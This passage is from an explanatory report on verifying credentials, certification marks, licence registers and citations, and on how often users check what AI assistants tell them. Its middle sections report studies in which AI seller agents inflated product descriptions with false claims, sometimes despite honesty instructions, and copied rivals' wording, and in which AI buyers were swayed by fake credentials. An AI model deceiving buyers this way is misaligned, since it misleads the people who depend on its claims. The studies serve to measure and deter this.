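| Semantic hallucination (a plausible title that doesn't exist) | 1 | 63 |

Assuming that no citation got the same label twice, 33 of the 100 had a working identifier that belonged to an unrelated work. A checker that tested only whether links open would have passed all 33. The counts depend on one person's reading of GPTZero's notes. Ansari also treats the fact that every citation failed in more than one way as a critical finding, but the method almost guaranteed this result by giving each citation two labels.

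Web search doesn't remove the problem. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search on, for the publication details of 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Some errors were isolated, such as a wrong page number. In other entries, the author, title and venue were all wrong, which the paper calls "wholesale entry substitution".

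The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3% when software fetched each record from a bibliographic database and the model corrected its entry against that record. This works only if the software finds the right record. When Rao and Callison-Burch used the same tool to build their answer key, it sometimes had to search by title, and for 54 medical papers it returned a work with a different title. They caught these mismatches because they had required at least 85% of the words in the titles to match.

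### Clone firms

In finance, fraudsters deliberately attach real identifiers to fake firms. The FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016) explains that they often use the name and address of an authorised firm and may also copy its reference number. Some copy the firm's whole website and change only the phone number. Others send customers to the genuine website but contact them from a different number, or claim that the register's contact details are out of date. That claim gives customers a reason to dismiss the one part of the check that would expose the fraud. In January 2021 the FCA publicised figures from Action Fraud, Britain's fraud-reporting centre, that put losses to clone investment firms in 2020 at more than £78 million.

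boosst Limited is a genuine financial planning firm with the reference number 791683 and an address in Hulcote. According to Financial Planning Today's *FCA warns over financial planning firm clone*, its clone used the same name, gave an address in Ampthill, and appeared to be promoting cryptocurrency and other high-risk investments. Anyone who searched the register for the name would have found an authorised firm. The address, phone number and website would have given the clone away.

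In another case, the FCA listed a clone whose web address differed from the genuine trading name by only one dot. Software has to tolerate small differences when comparing firms' names, but with the same tolerance here it would accept the clone, because the two are about 95% similar. So web addresses, phone numbers and licence numbers need an exact match.

A clone can also copy a firm that no longer has permission to trade. The FCA warned that fraudsters were using the name and registered office of UK Finance Online Limited, a real company it had previously authorised. The name and address match the official company record, so the user has to check the firm's status to see the problem.

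The FCA warns that scammers may mix genuine details with false ones, including false reference numbers, so a few matching fields prove little. Fraudsters can copy anything the register publishes, but a clone usually has to change at least one contact detail, because otherwise the customer would reach the genuine firm. This makes the phone number and web address more informative than the name, reference number and status together. Calling the firm on the number in the register is better still, since the customer then doesn't need to spot a difference.

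The automated check described earlier for Eastside Electric would miss a clone that copied the firm's name and licence number. The assistant should also compare the contact details on the website with those in the register, or give the user the register's contact details instead.

### Copied marks, approvals and licences

Products offer fewer clues than firms do, because a counterfeiter doesn't need the buyer to phone anyone. A printed logo, such as the fake UL mark on the eLink charger, costs almost nothing to copy.

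An approval number on a product helps only if the buyer compares the whole record with the product. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approves respirators such as N95 masks and publishes a list of approved models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it warned about masks that carried another company's valid approval number without permission. A hospital buyer who looked up such a number would have found a current approval for a real respirator, and would have had to notice that the listed maker or model did not match the mask.

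Other counterfeiters copied all the identifiers of a real product. By February 2021, US investigators had seized more than 10 million fake 3M masks. Where a fake carried 3M's name, model and approval number, all three matched the NIOSH list.

Contractors can misuse a real licence number in at least three ways. They can keep using their own after it has expired, in which case the name still matches but the licence is no longer valid. They can also use someone else's number, either under their own name, which won't match, or under the licence holder's. California law makes it a crime to use, with intent to defraud, any number other than that of one's own currently valid licence.

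Renting a licence is harder to detect. A California company can qualify for its licence through one person who has passed the examination and is legally expected to supervise the work. If the company pays that person for their name and they never visit a site, the licence record is correct in every field, but the homeowner doesn't get the expertise it implies.

### How AI shoppers respond to fake credentials

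Increasingly, an AI agent may read these claims before any person does. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants buy restaurant meals and contractors' services from AI agents representing businesses. In one set of tests, a business added fake credentials to its description. For instance, a restaurant claimed a place in the Michelin Guide, a James Beard award nomination, organic certification and an A+ health rating. The team measured how many of 3 possible payments the dishonest business received.

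| Model that did the buying | Response to the fake credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little change |
| GPT-4o | Paid dishonest businesses more under persuasion tactics in general |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Paid the dishonest business more |
| Qwen3-4B | Paid the dishonest business more |
| Qwen3-14B | Made too few payments to tell |

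The web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* paper doesn't quite match the paper. It names Claude Sonnet 4 as the resistant model, and one caption describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model that resisted fake credentials recognised them as fake. The assistants had no register to consult, and no business in the experiment had genuine credentials for comparison, so a model that ignored every credential would have looked just as resistant as one that distrusted only the false ones. Ignoring credentials was also the right strategy here, because Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase only on price and on whether it included the requested items and amenities. For the homeowner in Sacramento, an assistant that disregards licences would be nearly as unhelpful as one that believes every claimed licence.

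The assistants also compared offers very little. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never accepted the third. An agent that buys from whoever answers first is unlikely to check a register unless its developer makes it do so.

### AI sellers that inflate their claims

Businesses can also use AI to write their listings. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what AI sellers do when nobody asks them to lie. They set up markets for software tools that retrieve data from Amazon and Instagram, using ten real tools for each site. They first ran every tool to record which of 360 questions it could answer. An AI seller then rewrote each tool's description 19 times, instructed only to get the tool chosen more often. AI buyers saw only the descriptions.

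Five recent models acted as sellers, and all of them eventually claimed data that their tools had mostly failed to return. By the end, the sellers' own evidence contradicted at most 0.8 claims per description for each of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it contradicted 4.7 claims per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram.

The Gemini sellers also behaved much like clone firms. They copied the wording of the most popular tools, and in one round six descriptions opened with the same sentence as the product-data tool they were imitating. One seller's database of business contacts could answer none of the questions, and buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a product-data tool.

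Once the descriptions were alike, the buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. With the other four models as sellers, the buyers kept most or all of their success, and the longer descriptions often helped them choose.

In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the inflation mild. But the business writes its seller's instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform display its own records of what each tool returns. These records would serve the same purpose for software tools as a licence register does for electricians, provided that the platform attached each record to the right tool.

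An honesty instruction had much less effect in a simulation with older and smaller models, reported in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Sellers could see some of a product's true features and wrote listings to compete with rivals. Even with the instruction, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. When GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as buyers and were shown an honest listing and an otherwise identical one with false features added, they chose the one with false features at least 95% of the time. A buyer with no way to check the features had little reason to choose differently.

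### Penalties and deposits

Yang and colleagues then tried to deter the false claims. Their simulated platform couldn't see which claims were true, so it lowered a seller's reputation according to buyers' complaints:

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*D* is the share of buyers who complain, *τ* is the share that the platform forgives, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set how harsh the penalty is. With the paper's values of 7.5% for *τ* and 3.6 for *λ*, and *c* set to 1 for simplicity, an honest seller loses nothing if 5% of buyers complain by mistake. A seller with 20% complaints loses 0.26 if its reputation is 0.3 and 0.53 if it is 0.9. The rule is stricter with trusted sellers because buyers scrutinise them less, so each complaint probably reflects more deception.

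Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. The penalty alone protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales, but it barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. The sellers cut back their false claims only when the platform also gave them a note after each fall in reputation, asking them to reconsider their recent behaviour.

Any system based on complaints needs buyers to notice problems. With a 7.5% allowance, a seller who invents every claim escapes the penalty if fewer than 7.5% of the buyers it misleads complain. This may happen with house wiring, where a fault can stay hidden behind the wall for years. Buyers can see a mismatched licence number on the first day, before anyone has been harmed, so they can complain about it even if they wouldn't notice the bad wiring.

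*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a deposit instead. In the simulation, a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A challenge cost the buyer $1. If buyers challenge a share *p* of the false claims, a seller who backs false claims earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, so selling high-quality products honestly earns more once *p* exceeds 25%.

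The average number of sales of misrepresented goods fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, even though total sales rose. The deposit reduced these sales much less when the team put the sellers in a price war, from 9.8 to 8.0. These results are rough indications, because all the agents used GPT-4o, an old model, and there were only five runs of each version.

The simulation also assumed that buyers learn the true quality after purchase and that every challenge gets the right verdict. Both assumptions fail for wiring but nearly hold for the claim "this licence number is ours", which an outsider can usually check by comparing a few fields. A marketplace could therefore require a deposit on identifiers much more easily than on promises of good workmanship.

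### A lookup that compares every field

Suppose an assistant is about to recommend a 65-watt phone charger from a fictional brand, Norvolt. The listing gives a UL file number. The software opens the record and compares it with the listing:

| Field | Listing | Record for that file number |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Norvolt | Brightmoor Lighting |
| Address | Shenzhen | Ningbo |
| Product and model | NV-65 charger | BL-12 power supply for LED lamps |
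| Status | Certified | Active |

The number exists and the certification is active, so someone who checked only those two things would have accepted the charger. The company and address don't match, but many brands buy their chargers from a factory, and the certification may be in the factory's name. However, the record doesn't cover the NV-65, so the assistant shouldn't call the charger certified based on this number. It could search the database for Norvolt and the model name in case the seller printed the wrong number. If it finds nothing, it could recommend another charger or say that it found no valid certification.

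The fields need different rules. The software should require an exact match for the model, because one changed letter can mean a different product. It can accept "Ltd" for "Limited" in a company name. It should read the status from the record and ignore any status given in the listing. For a firm or a contractor, it should check the scope of the permission or licence instead of the model, and the phone number and web address are the most useful fields.

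If Norvolt's real charger were certified, a counterfeit that copied its brand, address, model and file number would still match every field in the record. The record describes a design that UL tested and a factory that UL inspects, but it can't show whether the buyer's charger came from that factory. Buying directly from the maker or an authorised retailer reduces this risk more than any further comparison with the record.

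Giving each item its own number can help. Since 2019, most packs of prescription medicine in the European Union have carried a unique code, which the pharmacy scans and marks as used when it dispenses the pack. If a counterfeiter copies one code onto 1,000 packs, the system accepts the first pack that a pharmacy dispenses and raises an alert at the next. The first pack could still be fake, and the alert may then fall on the genuine one, but the pharmacist learns that something is wrong.

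## Do marks and registers tell good products and professionals from bad?

Even when a charger's certification is genuine, current and attached to the right model, the buyer needs to know how much more likely a certified charger is to be good than an uncertified one. That depends largely on how often bad chargers get certified.

### The arithmetic of a mark

In a hypothetical market of 100 sellers, 70 are good. If 90% of the good sellers and 30% of the bad ones hold a mark, then 63 good sellers and 9 bad ones have it. The probability that a marked seller is good is 63 ÷ 72, or 87.5%. If the certifier becomes laxer and gives the mark to 80% of the bad sellers, 24 of them have it, and the probability falls to 63 ÷ 87, or about 72%. A buyer who picked a seller at random would have a 70% chance of getting a good one.

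Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a shortcut:

odds that a marked seller is good = odds for any seller × (share of good sellers with the mark ÷ share of bad sellers with the mark)

The odds start at 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. The stricter certifier multiplies them by three, to 7 to 1, while the laxer one multiplies them by only 1.125. A ratio of one makes a mark worthless, and a ratio below one makes it a bad sign. With the same 70 good sellers in every 100, four invented marks would work out like this:

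| Mark | Good sellers with it | Bad sellers with it | Chance that a marked seller is good | Chance that an unmarked seller is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and fairly strict | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| Common and lax | 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| Rare and very strict | 20% | 2% | 96% | 66% |
| More popular with bad sellers | 20% | 40% | 54% | 76% |

A rare, strict mark is an excellent reason to choose a seller, but its absence is a poor reason to reject one, because unmarked sellers are nearly as good as the average seller. An assistant could reasonably rank sellers with such a mark much higher while still listing those without it. Excluding unmarked sellers makes more sense when nearly every good seller has the mark.

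A C-10 licence is compulsory for electricians installing the dryer circuit in Sacramento, so it can't help the homeowner choose between two who can lawfully do the work. Both may still be better than the homeowner's choices would otherwise be, because the licence keeps out people who would fail the examination.

### When bad sellers want the seal more

Real marks can end up in the table's last row. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe or its competitor BBBOnLine. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the holders of each seal with about half a million other popular sites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs the sites offered and checked for spyware.

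| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. The pattern held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

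Direct Revenue held the TRUSTe seal. Its advertising software tracked the websites people visited and reinstalled itself after they removed it. A company like that has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep it out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. In its first ten years, TRUSTe reportedly revoked two certifications. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

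When an early version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that all the others had to make changes before being certified. The rejection rate doesn't refute the criticism, because a certifier that rejected 12% of good applicants and 12% of bad ones would not be distinguishing between them.

A better defence for TRUSTe was that its rules covered privacy policies but did not restrict software downloads or the volume of email, so a site could obey all of them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If both points are right, an assistant that mentions a seal also has to explain what it covers.

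The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal worked is weaker. Three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if it had certified sites at random, and chance could easily produce that difference. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the seal was associated with lower trustworthiness, although that result wasn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but this made it slow. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing, and it then closed the programme to new applicants.

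TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. (The 5.4% figure is higher because it covers only the most popular sites.) Edelman had only recent ratings and applied them to every year, so some early members may have changed. One explanation is that respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable firms could then benefit from by joining, because users were slow to notice the change. An assistant may also rely on a mark's old reputation, since much of its training text describes the mark as it used to be.

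These seals are too old to show which websites to trust now, but lax renewal continued for years. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013.

### Breast implants with a genuine CE mark

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark that it had obtained properly. A manufacturer can put the mark on a charger without outside assessment, but implants require it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implant's design in 2004. But from October 2002, PIP was filling implants with a cheaper silicone gel that wasn't in the approved design. According to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017), the scandal is thought to have affected about 300,000 women in 65 countries.

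A patient who checked the certificate would have found a real certifier, a current approval and the right model. But the record was for an implant filled with the approved gel, and she could not have learned from it that hers was different.

TÜV Rheinland could have found out that PIP was using unapproved gel from the company's own accounts. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, reviewed evidence that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the figures for the approved gel intact. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV Rheinland inspected the purchasing department, but it gave notice of its visits and did not act on the mismatch between purchases and production.

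TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to separate this gel from PIP's many other materials and these implants from its other products, and allow for stocks left over from earlier years. TÜV Rheinland also cited official figures for 2002 to 2007, in which PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' (roughly 0.04%). The rate rose only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, they support checking the accounts, because complaints and failure rates would have given no warning for seven years.

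Judges have disagreed about how much a certifier has to do. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported TÜV Rheinland's position that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, unless evidence suggested a problem. In 2023 the Cour de cassation decided that the missing gel purchases were such evidence, and upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. It sent the question of damages to another court because the appeal judges had dated the consequences from 2001,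 before the fraud began.

Identifiers did later affect which victims were compensated. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. It rejected the claims of 6,205 others because their documents didn't show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

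### The dispute over unannounced audits in 2026

After the scandal, the EU tightened its rules with a 2017 regulation that requires certifiers of medical devices to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would relax these rules. Certifiers would make routine audits less often, do more of them remotely, and arrive unannounced only when they have a specific reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).

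The Commission argues that the present system also harms patients. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, notes that, according to an official evaluation, the rules caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays before patients could get new devices.

In July 2026 the certifiers protested in an open letter to the EU's lawmakers. TÜV-Verband, the association of German certifiers, warned in its press release *Medizinprodukte* that inspectors would often discover defects only after someone became suspicious or patients had been hurt. The certifiers have a financial interest here because manufacturers pay them for audits, and TÜV-Verband also complained in the release that the proposal endangers their finances.

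PIP's history still supports their main point. A for-cause visit happens only if someone notices a cause. At PIP, the cause was in the purchasing records from 2004, but it prompted no surprise visits. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, the mark on a medical device will look the same, but buyers will have less reason to rely on it. An assistant that values certifications would need to keep track of changes like this.

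### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make audits more truthful comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked on it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The state already required each plant to hire an outside auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The safeguards were good on paper: audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as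 $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them all.

The researchers assigned half of the plants at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
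- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were suspiciously just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' emissions vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

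As a rough calculation, suppose that half of all readings are within the limit and that auditors report those correctly. Out of 100 readings, the old system would produce 50 true passes and 29 false ones, so 63% of passes would be genuine. The new system would produce only 6 false passes, which raises the share to 89%, but someone relying on the audits would see the same certificate under either system.

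Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was mostly the arrangement rather than a few dishonest people. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package and so can't separate their effects, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

The fall in pollution may not carry over to consumer marks, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down or cut off its electricity, while a charger maker with a bad report may sell without the mark. The improvement in auditors' honesty seems more likely to transfer, since certifiers elsewhere also depend for business on the companies they assess. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015.

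### Supplements and tests of what is in the bottle

Dietary supplements are a good case for a mark because buyers can't see the dose and US law doesn't require government approval before sale. In *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US* (2023), Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested 25 products sold as sleep aids. The labels on 22 were inaccurate, and the products with measurable melatonin contained 74% to 347% of the stated amount.

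The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a non-profit organisation that sets standards for medicines, offers supplement makers a voluntary mark. USP tests the product, audits the factory, and later buys samples from shops to test again. In a 2013 study, Erin LeBlanc and colleagues found that vitamin D pills contained between 9% and 146% of the stated dose. Pills from the one manufacturer with USP's mark were generally closer to the stated dose. This is very weak evidence that the mark identifies better products, because it comes from a single manufacturer.

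Perhaps that manufacturer was already careful and applied because it knew it would pass. That would matter to a regulator deciding whether to make every company apply, since the mark might not improve the careless ones. It needn't matter to a shopper, because a mark that careful makers seek and careless ones avoid is useful even if it changes no maker's behaviour. TRUSTe's seal was likewise misleading because of which companies sought it, in its case the less trustworthy ones.

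USP's mark on a vitamin D supplement covers what is in the pill and how the company made it, but isn't evidence that vitamin D will help the person who takes it. An assistant asked for "a supplement that works" could recommend a verified product and still give poor advice.

### What a clean record says about a professional

Registers of people have a different weakness, because they show misconduct only if someone reports it and the record isn't later removed. American investors can look up a broker or financial adviser in BrokerCheck, a free register run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. It lists past employers, customer disputes and disciplinary actions.

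Records like these predict behaviour. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. According to an earlier version of the paper, prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

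A clean record is much less informative than a bad one. If the 7% of advisers with a misconduct record are five times as risky as average, they account for about 35% of new misconduct. The other 93% account for the remaining 65%, so a clean record lowers an adviser's estimated risk by only about 30%. An assistant recommending an adviser should treat "BrokerCheck shows no misconduct" as a modest point in the adviser's favour.

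A client learns even less from an adviser's current registration. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but Egan and colleagues found that other firms hire many of them. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers had misconduct records, over twice the national share. A client choosing between two advisers with clean records may therefore benefit from checking their colleagues' records.

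Some records look clean because the broker has had an entry deleted, a process called expungement. This has a fair purpose, since customers sometimes make false or mistaken complaints. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, counted 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

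*Deleting Misconduct* found that brokers with expunged records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had mostly been removing false complaints, these brokers should have behaved about as well as everyone else. So the deleted entries often contained information that the next client could have used but could no longer look up. In October 2023, FINRA began to require a unanimous decision from three arbitrators for many requests, so the 84% approval rate may be out of date.

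This weakness probably affects other registers. Since California's licensing board can't disclose every complaint, an assistant that finds none in a contractor's record should say "no disclosed complaints" instead of "no complaints".

### What makes a mark informative

Who pays for a mark affects how far it can be trusted, but a mark paid for by the maker can still be trustworthy. Makers pay for nearly all marks, and BBBOnLine charged almost as much as TRUSTe. It matters more whether a company that fails can find a more lenient certifier, as plants in Gujarat could. A charger maker that UL turns down can go to Intertek, but the US workplace safety agency oversees both laboratories and recognises the standards they test against, which limits how far they can compete on leniency.

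Retesting even a small sample is useful if nobody knows in advance which items it will include. Suppose an auditor falsifies one reading at each of 15 plants, and inspectors repeat a random 20% of readings. The chance that they miss all 15 false readings is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5%. Testing products bought in ordinary shops is better still, because the maker can't prepare a special batch for the inspector.

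A certifier must also be able and willing to withdraw a mark. Few withdrawals could mean that nearly every holder complies, or that nobody is checking. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years looked bad mainly because SiteAdvisor had found 50 untrustworthy members. A register that lists withdrawn marks, with dates and reasons, helps outsiders judge whether the certifier enforces its standards.

Even the strictest mark covers only what its test measures, as the rating for portable air conditioners showed. An assistant can reduce the problem by saying what the certifier tested, such as "tested for fire and electric shock", instead of calling a product "certified".

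These features are only indirect signs, and Gujarat's original rules would have scored fairly well on several of them. Measuring how marked and unmarked products perform would be better. Regulators and consumer groups already buy and test products, so they could publish the results separately for products with and without each mark. If 5% of marked chargers and 20% of unmarked ones failed a safety test, an assistant would have a good reason to prefer the marked ones and a rough idea of how large a bonus to give them. If both groups failed equally often, the assistant should give the mark no safety bonus.

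## Do users check, and does checking help them?

Even a register that reliably separates good electricians from bad ones doesn't help a homeowner who never consults it. Most people who use AI assistants report checking at least some answers, but studies that record clicks find much less checking.

### What people report and what they do

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2025 who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified responses some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. They most often searched online for more information or read the sources the chatbot gave. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) found a similar pattern in Kenya and Nigeria, where 84.6% of 411 AI users said they cross-checked answers, mostly with Google. Those respondents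 were mainly young and well educated, and had volunteered through social media and professional networks.

Browsing records give a very different impression. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the pages that 900 US adults visited in March 2025, as recorded by an app they had installed. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

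The survey and the browsing data can both be right, because the survey counts people and Pew counts visits. Someone who checks one answer in fifty is still part of the 94.7%. If the 14 people who always verify checked every answer and the rest of that group checked one in fifty, only about 3% of answers would be checked.

Pew's method also misses some checks. It counted a click only if the next page the user opened was one of the first three links in the summary. Its 1% figure therefore leaves out anyone who opened a fourth link or looked for evidence elsewhere, such as a homeowner who types a licence number into the licensing board's page. Most checking may happen outside the links an AI provides. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked 199 people as they answered questions with a chatbot's help, and links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages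 they visited.

Many Google searches don't need checking, because subjects like the weather or a film's release date are rarely important. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

People probably check more when they know someone is watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran one study in which 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT, and another in which 308 people worked online by themselves. The rate of clicking on sources was 63.8% in the first and 25.8% in the second. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap is a good reason to distrust high rates from supervised studies, and perhaps from surveys in which people report their own checking.

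None of these studies measured licence lookups. Hiring an electrician is rarer and more expensive than reading a search summary, so people may look up a licence more often than they open a citation.

### Citations that people trust without reading

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect people who mostly don't look at them. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which sent them to GPT-4 and showed up to three sentences of each reply. Participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer, depending on their group. Some participants got citations to pages that Google had found for the answer, while others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about baking. Participants then rated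 their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance, so the first citation seems to have accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression suggests this effect was small. Including citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The analysis also treated each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all of these differences look more certain than they are.

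Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%). This figure is generous, because moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check even if the participant never opened the page. The share is higher when counted by person instead of by answer, because 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once.

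When people did check random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Glancing at the address may have been enough to remove unwarranted trust. But participants chose when to check, so those who did may already have been sceptical. After checking a random citation, they rated the next few answers about as highly as before. A homeowner who catches an assistant giving one false licence number might similarly accept the next one.

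In a smaller study that covered more chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine systems. Even with that task, they hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with students hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

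Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how badly people perform without a check. The 5,151 participants, all US adults, each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One recommended watering the plant daily, and another gave a maximum dose about three times too high. Some screenshots also displayed source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, or both.

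Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a statement of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The averages were the same for answers presented with high and low confidence, respectively, so the chatbot's stated confidence affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was true. In a separate interview, one user took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

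The source icons and confidence labels had only small effects on trust, and these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants saw screenshots, which they couldn't click on, so the experiment did not measure how often people check. But if readers can barely distinguish a dangerous dose from a safe one, giving them something to look up could help a great deal if they use it.

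### What people gain by checking

In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. They had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of people who went along with Theta's answer.

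| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
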